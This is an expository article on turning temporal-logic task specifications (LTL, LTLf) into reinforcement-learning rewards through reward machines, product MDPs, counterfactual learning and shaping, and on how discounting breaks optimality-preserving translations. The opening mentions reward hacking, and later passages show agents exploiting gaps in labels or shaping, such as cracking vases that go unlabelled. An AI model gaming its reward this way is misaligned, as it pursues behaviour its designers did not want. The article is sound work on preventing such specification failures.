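# Specifying reinforcement-learning rewards with temporal logic and reward machines, and how discounting complicates the specification

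## Tasks, traces, rewards and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. Alur, Bastani and colleagues warn in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that writing this rule can be tedious and error-prone. A badly written rule can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects its reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to write the task first in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what happens and when, and then derive the reward from that statement.

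The derivation is harder than a direct translation for two reasons. First, many tasks depend on the order of events, while the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the present situation. Second, most learning algorithms discount rewards, counting them for less the later they come, whereas an ordinary statement in temporal logic is either true or false of a sequence of events, however long the events take.

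### The environment and the return

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair.

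A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it looks only at the present state and gives a probability to each action there; more elaborate policies also consult the past. The learner wants a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which for rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1.

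Discounting keeps the total of bounded rewards finite even if an agent runs forever. Without it, an agent that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 1 at every second step both have infinite totals, so we cannot tell from the totals that the first is doing better. With γ below 1 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Discounting also gives the return a convenient recursive form: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses this relation to update its estimates.

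The other reason is that discounting limits the effect of the distant future. Everything from step T onwards can change the return by at most γᵀ/(1 − γ), again with rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, that is about 0.004 out of a possible 100. A learner can therefore ignore what lies beyond some horizon with almost no loss of return. Alur and colleagues treat this as a useful side effect, since people mostly introduce discounting to express that a payoff is worth more today than tomorrow. For learning theory, the side effect may be more valuable than the original purpose, because no learner ever observes an infinite future.

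However, discounting makes a late failure count for less than an early one, even when the designer considers them equally bad. Suppose the designer wants a vase never to break and sets a penalty of 1 for breaking it. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the vase at step 1,000 reduces the return by only about 0.00004.

### From states to traces

A state in an MDP may be a grid position or a camera image, but people describe tasks in terms of things like coffee and offices. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small office world that has become a common example. A robot moves one cell at a time in any of the four compass directions. It picks up coffee when it enters certain cells, delivers it when it enters the office, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one.

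A simplified version needs three propositions, that is, statements that are true or false at each step: c (the robot is at the coffee machine), o (it is in the office) and d (it is stepping on something fragile). The labelling function connects these words to the model. It takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true there, so the coffee machine's cell gets the label {c} and an empty stretch of corridor gets the empty set ∅. (Toro Icarte and colleagues let the label depend on the action and the resulting state as well, which changes little.) As the robot moves, the labels of the states it passes through form a sequence such as

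∅, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}, {o}, …

This sequence is the trace of the run. A temporal-logic formula describes only the trace, so the specification cannot depend on anything the labelling function fails to register. If a cracked vase does not count as d, a robot can crack vases and still satisfy the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) similarly objects that reward machines, small automata that output rewards as they read a trace, cannot represent even tasks whose reward depends only on the present state unless they have a suitable labelling function. Someone can write the labels for a grid world by hand in a minute, but labelling what a robot's camera records is a perception problem of its own.

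### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to Amir Pnueli's 1977 work on specifying how programs should behave. A formula combines propositions using the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Reading | True at a given step when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true one step later | The light is green at the next step: X green |
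| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step | The bus comes sooner or later: F bus |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step | The gas stays off: G off |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that | The phone rings until someone answers: ringing U answered |

Until (U) is stricter than the English word "until". "The phone rings until someone answers" may pass as true in conversation even if nobody ever picks up, but ringing U answered is then false, because φ U ψ requires ψ to happen. F and G are abbreviations. F φ means true U φ, where "true" is a condition that always holds, and G φ means ¬F¬φ, or that there is no step at which φ fails. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at its first step. LTL is defined over infinite traces, and a variant for tasks that end, LTLf, is defined over finite ones.

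Standard control problems have very short formulas in this notation. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the task of balancing a pole on a cart as G up, and the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley as F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up. The nested operators require the pendulum to stay up from some step onward, but allow it to fall any number of times before that.

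The office robot has to fetch coffee, then reach the office, and never step on anything fragile:

F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d

F o means that the robot reaches the office at some point. Because F o is inside the brackets with c, this must happen at or after the moment the robot is at the coffee machine. The looser formula F c ∧ F o requires both visits but allows them in either order. The second half, G ¬d, applies to the whole infinite trace, including everything the robot does after the delivery. The full formula also allows behaviour that a person might not have thought about. The robot may wander through the office before it fetches the coffee, provided that it comes back afterwards, and there is no limit on how long it may take.

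In a stochastic environment, a policy can produce different traces on different runs, so a natural score for it is its satisfaction probability, the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. This equals the policy's average score if each trace scores 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from LTL specifications, defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises this probability.

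Suppose the robot has two routes to the office, both passing the coffee machine, and that it parks safely in the office once it has delivered. The short route gets it there at step 5 with probability 0.9, and otherwise it breaks something on the way. The long route always gets it there at step 20 without breaking anything. A single broken object makes G ¬d permanently false, so the short route has a satisfaction probability of 0.9 and the long route has 1. The long route is better by this measure, and would be even if it took 20,000 steps, because arrival times do not affect the probability. A learner that discounts may choose differently, depending on γ.

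### Why a reward on states cannot express an order

It would be convenient to skip the logic and put a reward on the right cells. A corridor of three cells is enough to show why that fails. The coffee machine is at the left end, the office at the right end and the hall between them. The robot starts in the hall and at each step may move one cell or stand still. Compare two traces:

- hall, coffee, hall, office: ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}
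- hall, hall, hall, office: ∅, ∅, ∅, {o}

Both runs end in the same state at the same step, but only the first completes the task. In the second, the agent arrives empty-handed. A reward for success would have to be 1 at the end of the first run and 0 at the end of the second, but a function of the state assigns only one value to "office".

Adding a reward at the coffee machine does not help, because whatever rewards the three cells give, some run that fails the task earns at least as much as every run that completes it. From step 1 onwards the robot collects one of the three rewards at every step, so its discounted return is a weighted average of them, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). This average cannot exceed the largest reward. The robot can make the average equal the largest reward by going straight to the cell that gives it and staying there forever, but then it never visits both the coffee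 machine and the office.

Letting the reward also depend on the action makes no difference. When rewards and transitions depend only on the present state and action, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. In the hall, such a policy always turns left, always turns right, or never moves, but the task requires the robot to turn left on the first visit and right on the next.

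Rewards that depend on history in this way are called non-Markovian, and they are common. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. A state that records only current requests and deliveries is not enough to determine whether the robot has earned the reward.

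State-based reward can also fail to express tasks that don't depend on the order of events. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are environments and tasks that no Markovian reward function captures. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal. They also found that Markovian reward can express many tasks, and they gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given environment and task or determine that none exists.

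One extra bit in the state, recording whether the robot has been to the coffee machine, fixes the problem in the coffee task. The two runs above then end in different states, "office, coffee fetched" and "office, no coffee", so an ordinary reward function can assign them different rewards. An MDP enlarged in this way is called a product MDP because each of its states pairs a state of the environment with a state of some memory device. A reward machine is one such device. *RM-VLM* (2026), which is about building reward machines from plain-language instructions, describes their states as summaries of the task's history.

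Temporal-logic rewards began as a response to the difficulty of finding the right bits by hand as tasks grow. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) attached rewards to temporal-logic formulas and gave an algorithm that automatically builds an equivalent MDP, with enough history in its states for standard methods to solve it. Their formulas described the past, using operators such as "previously" and "once in the past". An example in their 1997 follow-up, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, rewards reaching a goal within k steps of a request.

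### Two places for a discount

Discounting can enter this scheme at two points, which are easy to confuse because both involve multiplying by a number below 1 for every step of delay.

The learner applies the discount factor γ when it adds up its rewards. Suppose the coffee task is specified by the plain formula and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it delivers. A delivery at step 20 contributes γ²⁰ to the return, about 0.82 at γ = 0.99. The formula is equally true of a delivery at step 5 and one at step 20, so the preference for speed comes entirely from discounting.

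In discounted LTL, the factor λ is part of the formula. It is attached to the temporal operators, and a trace gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of true or false. Under the formula F_λ o, a trace that first reaches the office at step n scores λⁿ, and a trace that never reaches it scores 0. A delivery at step 20 is therefore a less complete success than an earlier one by the definition of the task, even if someone is only grading recorded runs and no learner is involved.

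When an engineer lowers γ to make training easier, the specified task stays the same, although the robot may well behave differently. Lowering λ changes the task itself. For formulas whose temporal operators all have the same λ, Alur and colleagues show how to build a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's score on every trace, provided the learner's γ is set to that λ.

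## Writing the task as a reward machine

The coffee task needs very little memory: whether the robot has fetched the coffee yet, and whether the task is already over. A reward machine keeps such facts in a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads the trace. In the simplest version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, a machine consists of

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀;
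- a set of terminal states, in which the machine stops (a task without an end has none);
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and reads the label σ;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the number the machine pays on that transition.

Their general version outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on things the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. Definitions vary slightly between papers. For example, the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has one designated accepting state and one designated rejecting state.

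For the coffee task, two working states and two terminal ones are enough.

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | contains d | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | contains c but not d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | contains d | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | contains o but not d | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

In the trace ∅, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}, the first two empty labels leave the machine in u₀. The label {c} moves it to u₁, where the next empty label changes nothing. The label {o} then moves it to "done" and gives a reward of 1. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

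The reward machine gives different rewards to the two corridor runs that no reward defined on cells could distinguish. Both runs end with the label {o}, but the machine is in u₁ when the first robot arrives and still in u₀ when the second one does, so the first robot receives a reward of 1 and the second receives 0.

### The product MDP

This reward still depends on history if we look only at the environment's states, but not in the product MDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent takes action a in s and lands in s′, the machine reads the label L(s′) and moves accordingly:

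P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward for this step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). Both expressions depend only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the reward is Markovian. The machine adds no randomness, because its current state and the label determine its next state.

The corridor's hall now appears twice, as ⟨hall, u₀⟩ and ⟨hall, u₁⟩. The optimal policy goes left in the first and right in the second. This fixed rule on the product is a finite-memory policy in the corridor itself, whose memory is the machine's state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes the same correspondence for a more general class of reward machines. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* that the translation works in both directions,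 so every policy in the original problem also has an equivalent in the product with the same rewards.

The product of an environment with |S| states and a reward machine with |U| states can have |S| × |U| states, and a learner may have to explore all of them. It does not have to construct them in advance, though. In practice, a program runs the machine alongside the environment and appends the machine's state to the agent's observations.

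### By hand or from a formula

A designer can specify a reward machine by hand, as in the table above, or write a formula in LTLf and have software compile it into a machine. Specifying the machine by hand suits small tasks and lets the designer attach any reward value to any transition.

In LTLf the trace ends, which slightly changes the meaning of the operators. G ¬d means that the robot breaks nothing before the episode ends. "Next" has two versions because the last step has no successor. At that step, the strong version is false and the weak version is true.

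Compilation rests on splitting each operator into a part about now and a part about later. F φ is true if φ is true now or if F φ is true from the next step on. G φ is true if φ is true now and G φ is true from the next step on. After reading a label, the compiler can therefore work out what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, and each distinct remainder becomes a state. For the coffee formula there are four:

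- At the start, the remainder is the whole formula, F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d.
- After the coffee machine, it simplifies to F o ∧ G ¬d.
- After the delivery, only G ¬d is left.
- After any label that contains d, the remainder is "false", and nothing can repair it.

The result is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has exactly one next state for each state and label. A state is accepting if the formula is true of a trace that stops there. Here only G ¬d is accepting. De Giacomo and colleagues turn the DFA into a reward machine by giving a reward r on every transition into an accepting state and 0 on every other transition. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the automaton of an LTLf formula as a simple reward machine with binary rewards.

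The compiled machine looks almost like the handwritten one, but it does not reward quite the same behaviour. The handwritten machine stops at the delivery, so the robot loses no reward if it breaks a vase on its way out. The machine of De Giacomo and colleagues gives a reward of r at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. A robot that stays in the office keeps receiving r, but stops receiving it permanently if it then steps on something fragile. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a reward only once, at the end of the episode, if the automaton is then in an accepting state. The formula determines which traces count as successes, but the designer still has to decide when to reward them.

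Compilation also handles cases that a person drawing the machine may overlook. If one cell were both coffee machine and office, the label {c, o} would satisfy c ∧ F o at once, and the compiled automaton would move directly to the delivered state. The handwritten table would move only to u₁ and would require another visit to the office.

A designer may want to reward several formulas at once, each by a different amount. The obvious method is to run one automaton per formula in parallel, but this multiplies their numbers of states. De Giacomo and colleagues merge the automata into a single machine that outputs the sum of the rewards, and then minimise it. If nobody needs to know which formula produced a given reward, the merged machine can be exponentially smaller, and it is never larger. They also let the designer attach rewards to four verdicts instead of two: temporarily false, temporarily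 true, permanently false and permanently true. Under the coffee formula, a trace is temporarily false until the delivery, temporarily true after it, and permanently false once something breaks. The designer can therefore penalise the agent as soon as success becomes impossible, without adding states to the machine.

### How large the automaton gets

In the worst case, the size of the DFA for an LTLf formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Each state is a remainder, which combines parts of the original formula using "and", "or" and "not". With n parts, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to them. A combination is determined by which of these assignments make it true, so there are at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ different combinations. The coffee formula has nine parts, counting itself, so the bound is 2⁵¹² states, but its automaton has only four.

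That gap is typical. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) pointed to evidence that the double exponential tends not to appear in practice. Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools build the automata for typical learning objectives in milliseconds, because people rarely nest temporal operators deeply. Counts of real specifications support this to a degree. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) counted how many formulas over infinite traces are obligations, meaning combinations of "this never happens" and "that eventually happens", which their tool translates efficiently into minimal automata. The coffee formula is an obligation, as are 40 of 55 widely used specification patterns, but they could confirm only 262 of the 959 formulas in the Synthesis Competition's collection.

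The number of labels grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible labels and 20 give more than a million, and every state needs a transition for each label. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, stress that this growth always happens, whereas the doubly exponential number of states is only a worst case. They store the transitions as decision diagrams, which test one proposition at a time and share common branches, so a state whose next transition depends only on d needs a single test. Large formulas remain hard to turn into DFAs. In LTLf synthesis, where software computes a controller directly from a specification, building the DFA was the main bottleneck in the first tool, and much of the later research has gone into avoiding it.

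For reinforcement learning, a reward machine's size often matters more than its compile time. A machine with 500 states may take a second to build, but it multiplies the state space by up to 500 throughout training.

### What the machines can express

A reward machine with one state can give any reward that depends only on the current step, if it can output reward functions and not just numbers. With more states, it can distinguish between histories whenever regular expressions can describe the difference, because regular languages are exactly the sets of sequences that finite automata recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this covers loops, conditions, safety constraints and subtasks in any order.

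LTLf is somewhat less expressive than reward machines. It can express only what star-free regular expressions can, which excludes, for example, the condition that the robot has visited the office an even number of times. A reward machine can track this with two states, switching between them at every visit. Designers who want a formula for it can use LDLf, an extension of LTLf that can express all regular languages.

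A finite reward machine cannot count without limit. With a few more states, it can check that the robot delivered at least three coffees, but it cannot check that deliveries match requests when any number of requests may be waiting. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) add memory to the machines.

The results of Abel and colleagues apply to the lower end of this scale, where the reward has no memory. In another of their examples with two states and two actions, the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward function makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal as well. Some tasks cannot be expressed even if the designer may choose γ along with the reward, and some even if the designer may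 choose the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

How far this applies to reward in general is open to dispute. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but no exact criterion for which tasks are expressible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) emphasizes that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own state space. A reward machine removes this restriction. If its labels include the agent's actions, it can store the choice made in one state and give reward only when the choice in the other state differs. It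 cannot help with another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, where the acceptable and forbidden policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical traces, so no reward, with or without memory, can distinguish them.

### Learning with the machine

Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning work on the product. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the best return available after taking action a in state s. After a step to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. In the product, the estimate becomes q(s, u, a) and nothing else changes. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline.

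The baseline ignores something useful, namely that the program contains the machine's rules. Suppose the robot walks from the hall into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this step does not help in state u₀. But the same step in u₁ would have led to "done" and paid 1, and a program can work this out from the table without moving the robot again. The method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) does so for every machine state after every step. From one real move it produces two experiences here:

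- ⟨hall, u₀⟩ to ⟨office, u₀⟩, reward 0
- ⟨hall, u₁⟩ to ⟨office, done⟩, reward 1

By the time the robot first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office. The invented experiences do not mislead it, because the chance that an action takes the robot from s to s′ is the same whether the machine is in u₀ or u₁. The standard convergence proof therefore still applies, and CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

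Toro Icarte and colleagues had introduced the same idea in their original 2018 paper, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, as Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate table q_u for each machine state u and uses every step to update all of them:

q_u(s, a) moves towards δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γ max q_u′(s′, a′), with u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)).

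QRM and CRM behave identically with tables. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state u, while CRM trains a single network that takes u as an extra input, which is much easier to program.

A third method, hierarchical learning for reward machines (HRM), trains a small policy for each transition of the reward machine, such as "get from u₀ to u₁", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns quickly, but each small policy ignores what comes after its own transition. For example, the policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when one slightly farther away is much closer to the office.

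### Reward shaping and the learner's γ

Even with these methods the coffee robot earns nothing until it delivers. Reward shaping adds payments along the way. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), its potential, and the learner receives

r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

instead of r. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(u′), and the second, which the learner discounts by γ, contributes −γΦ(u′). Only −Φ(u₀) remains, provided that all terminal states have potential 0. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

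The cancellation works only if the shaping term uses the learner's own γ. Suppose a designer gives plain differences, Φ(u′) − Φ(u), as the shaping reward to a learner that discounts at 0.9, and sets Φ(u₁) = 2 and the other potentials to 0. Fetching the coffee then gives a reward of 2, and holding it gives 0. Delivering it gives 1 for the task and −2 from shaping, a total of −1, so the robot does best to hold the coffee forever. With the correct term, γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), each step of holding the coffee gives −0.2, and holding it forever gives a discounted total of −2. Delivering it still gives −1, so the robot does better to deliver.

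Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label, compute the best return v(u) from each state, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). At γ = 0.9 this gives −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁. Waiting without coffee then earns 0.09 per step and waiting with coffee 0.1, which draws the agent towards the coffee. An odd side effect is that breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0, because it leads to a terminal state with potential 0. The optimal policy is still safe, because shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the discounted return of every run, even one that waits forever. During training, however, the agent receives an immediate reward for breaking things.

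### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods in four domains. In the office world, the agent had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four locations without breaking anything. A grid modelled on Minecraft had ten crafting tasks, such as getting wood and iron in either order and then using a factory. In the water world, the agent steered a ball and had to touch moving balls of given colours in a given order. The fourth domain, HalfCheetah, was a simulated running robot with six joints. They used Q-learning with tables for the office and Minecraft grids, double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, for the water world, and DDPG, which also handles continuous actions, for HalfCheetah. The running times below are averages, and those for the first three domains come from training on all tasks at once.

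| Domain | Outcome | Time, baseline | Time, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world | CRM quickly solves all tasks optimally; HRM starts faster but settles for worse policies | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid | Same order, with a much wider gap to the baseline | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Water world | CRM best | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
| HalfCheetah, running laps | CRM 9 laps, HRM about 6, baseline no better than random | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
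| HalfCheetah, reaching a far point | HRM in under 90 steps; CRM in 120 on some runs, but unreliably | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours |

On the lap task, the baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. The robot almost never completes a lap by accident, so there is no reward to learn from. CRM avoids this problem because a robot trying to reach one end often reaches the other by accident. On the second HalfCheetah task, the robot has to pass a series of points in one direction, and such accidents do not happen. HRM did better there because it gives a bonus at each point. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grids but not in the continuous domains.

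The comparisons are based on the number of environment steps, but CRM does more computing per step. In the water world, it trained on batches several times larger than the baseline's, in proportion to the number of machine states. In the Minecraft-like grid, it took almost 40 times as long for the same number of steps. The extra computing is worthwhile for a physical robot, because each step takes time and wears the hardware, but less clearly so in a fast simulator. The experiments also assume that the labelling function is always correct.

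### What newer work has added

Toro Icarte and colleagues left open whether their ideas would carry over to model-based learning, in which the agent estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) shows that they do. Its algorithm, QR-MaxRM, is given the reward machine in advance. Like CRM, it uses the fact that the environment behaves the same way whatever state the machine is in, so the agent can estimate each transition probability once instead of once per machine state. In office-world tasks, QR-MaxRM needed about a hundredth as many samples as the best earlier methods, and in one case about a thousandth.

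For robots with continuous states, Olivieri and colleagues combined CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as if its endpoint had been the goal. They also replaced the handwritten labelling function with a general-purpose solver that checks at each step whether a proposition holds. A proposition can be an inequality, such as "the car is within a distance r of point A". They trained a simulated car on parking tasks of increasing difficulty, with 20 runs per method. CRM alone worked well with larger automata but helped little when the goal was hard to find. On one of the harder tasks, only the combined method learned a successful policy.

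Adalat and colleagues extended counterfactual experience to several agents learning at once, each with its own LTLf formula and automaton. They replay a recorded sequence from other automaton states, keeping the observations, actions and end of the episode unchanged. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses another question from the original list, how to learn a reward machine without supplied labels.

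## Choosing the discount factor when only success counts

The handwritten reward machine for the coffee task gives a reward of 1 when the robot delivers and 0 at every other step. The task in the product MDP is therefore to reach a state in which the machine is in "done". This is a reachability specification, the simplest kind of task in temporal logic. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that every LTLf goal can take this form.

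A policy's satisfaction probability is its chance of ever arriving. A learner that discounts maximises something slightly different. A run that arrives at step k earns γᵏ, so the expected return is

P(arrive at step 1) · γ + P(arrive at step 2) · γ² + P(arrive at step 3) · γ³ + …

This sum depends on how likely the robot is to arrive and how long it takes, and γ determines how much probability of arriving the learner will trade for speed.

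### The two routes again

The short route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the long one takes 20 and always succeeds. At γ = 0.99, their expected returns are

- short route: 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856
- long route: 0.99²⁰ = 0.818

The learner takes the short route and breaks something one time in ten. More training would not change this, because taking the short route is the optimal policy for this reward and γ.

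The long route has the higher return when γ²⁰ > 0.9γ⁵, which means that γ must exceed 0.9^(1/15), or about 0.993. More generally, suppose a fast route arrives at step m with probability p, and a slow one arrives at step n with a higher probability q. The learner prefers the slow route only if

γ > (p/q)^(1/(n − m)).

The table shows how this threshold moves when the slow route always succeeds.

| Success probability of the fast route | Extra steps on the slow route | γ must exceed |
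|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.993 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 0.9993 |
| 0.999 | 15 | 0.99993 |
| 0.9 | 195 | 0.9995 |
| 0.9 | 19,995 | 0.999995 |

A designer may be able to work out the number of extra steps from a floor plan, but the fast route's success probability depends on the transition probabilities. The designer usually doesn't know these, and would have less need for learning if they did.

How much a wrong choice of γ lowers the probability of success varies by row. In the third row, a learner that picks the fast route loses only 0.001 of success probability, but in the last row it loses 0.1, even when γ is as high as 0.99999.

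The threshold also depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose an engineer sets γ = 0.995, which is high enough for the robot to prefer the long route, and then doubles the rate at which the robot chooses actions. The routes now take 10 and 40 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9965, and the robot switches to the short route even though the building is the same.

### Changing the reward instead

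The designer could leave γ at 0.99 and add a penalty for breaking things. If the accidents on the short route happen at step 3, a penalty of c lowers that route's return by 0.1 × 0.99³ × c, so the long route is better for any c above about 0.39.

But the required penalty also depends on the unknown probability. If the short route succeeds with probability 0.99, accidents are so rare that c must exceed about 12.7, so a cautious designer might set c = 13. Now suppose that the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the long corridor is locked. Taking the short route has an expected return of about −0.41, whereas standing still has a return of 0. The robot therefore stays where it is and satisfies the specification with probability 0, when it could have done so with probability 0.9.

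Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward avoids all problems of this kind, though a better-designed reward might avoid this particular one.

### No translation works in every environment

Their theorem is about translations. They define a translation as a computable function that takes the original specification and the environment's states, actions, starting state and labelling function, but not its transition probabilities. It returns a new specification, for example a reward machine and a discount factor. The translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the new specification is also optimal for the original one.

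The theorem is that no translation from reachability to discounted reward preserves optimality. The proof uses four states and one decision. From the start state, the robot can either take a shortcut, which leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end, or enter a waiting room, where at each step it moves to the goal with probability q and otherwise stays. Suppose that some reward machine and some γ lead the robot to the right choice for all values of p and q.

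1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. The shortcut always reaches the goal and the waiting room never does, so the shortcut must have the higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Choose a step T so late that everything after it can change the return by at most ε/2. Such a step exists for every γ below 1, because discounting limits the effect of the distant future.
3. Now make q positive, but so small that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step T. Lower p very slightly as well. Neither change does much to the two returns, so the shortcut still has the higher one.
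4. The waiting room now leads to the goal with probability 1, since a robot that keeps getting a chance of q will eventually leave. The shortcut succeeds only with probability p, which is below 1. The policy with the higher return is therefore the wrong one.

With the plain reward of 1 on arrival, the error can be large. At γ = 0.99, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the shortcut has a return of 0.89 and the waiting room 0.09. If q is small enough, the learner will prefer even a shortcut that nearly always fails. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore describe the result as also ruling out translations that preserve near-optimality.

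The proof does not require a reward machine to have finitely many states, so it covers every reward that depends on the history of the run, and extra memory does not help. Alur, Bansal and colleagues add that a small modification gives the same result for safety specifications such as G ¬d.

The theorem depends on discounting. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival and the learner maximises the long-run average reward, that average exactly equals the satisfaction probability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends average-reward translations to all of LTL, including tasks that never end.

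### Blackwell optimality

In the two-route example, every γ above 0.993 gives the right answer. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a similar threshold, a γ₀ below 1 such that a single policy is optimal for every discount factor from γ₀ up to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why the ranking of policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. It is enough to consider policies that take one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of those. The return of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Across all pairs of policies and all starting states, there is therefore a last value of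 γ below 1 at which any two returns cross, and the ranking stays the same above it. For the two routes, the difference is γ⁵(γ¹⁵ − 0.9), and the only crossing is at about 0.993.

With a reward of 1 on arrival, a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest possible satisfaction probability. As γ approaches 1, γᵏ approaches 1 for every k, so each policy's return approaches its probability of ever arriving. A policy with a lower probability than another therefore has a lower return once γ is close enough to 1.

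This does not contradict the theorem about translations. For any fixed transition probabilities, some γ is high enough. The theorem concerns a designer who must choose the reward and γ before knowing the transition probabilities, which could take any values.

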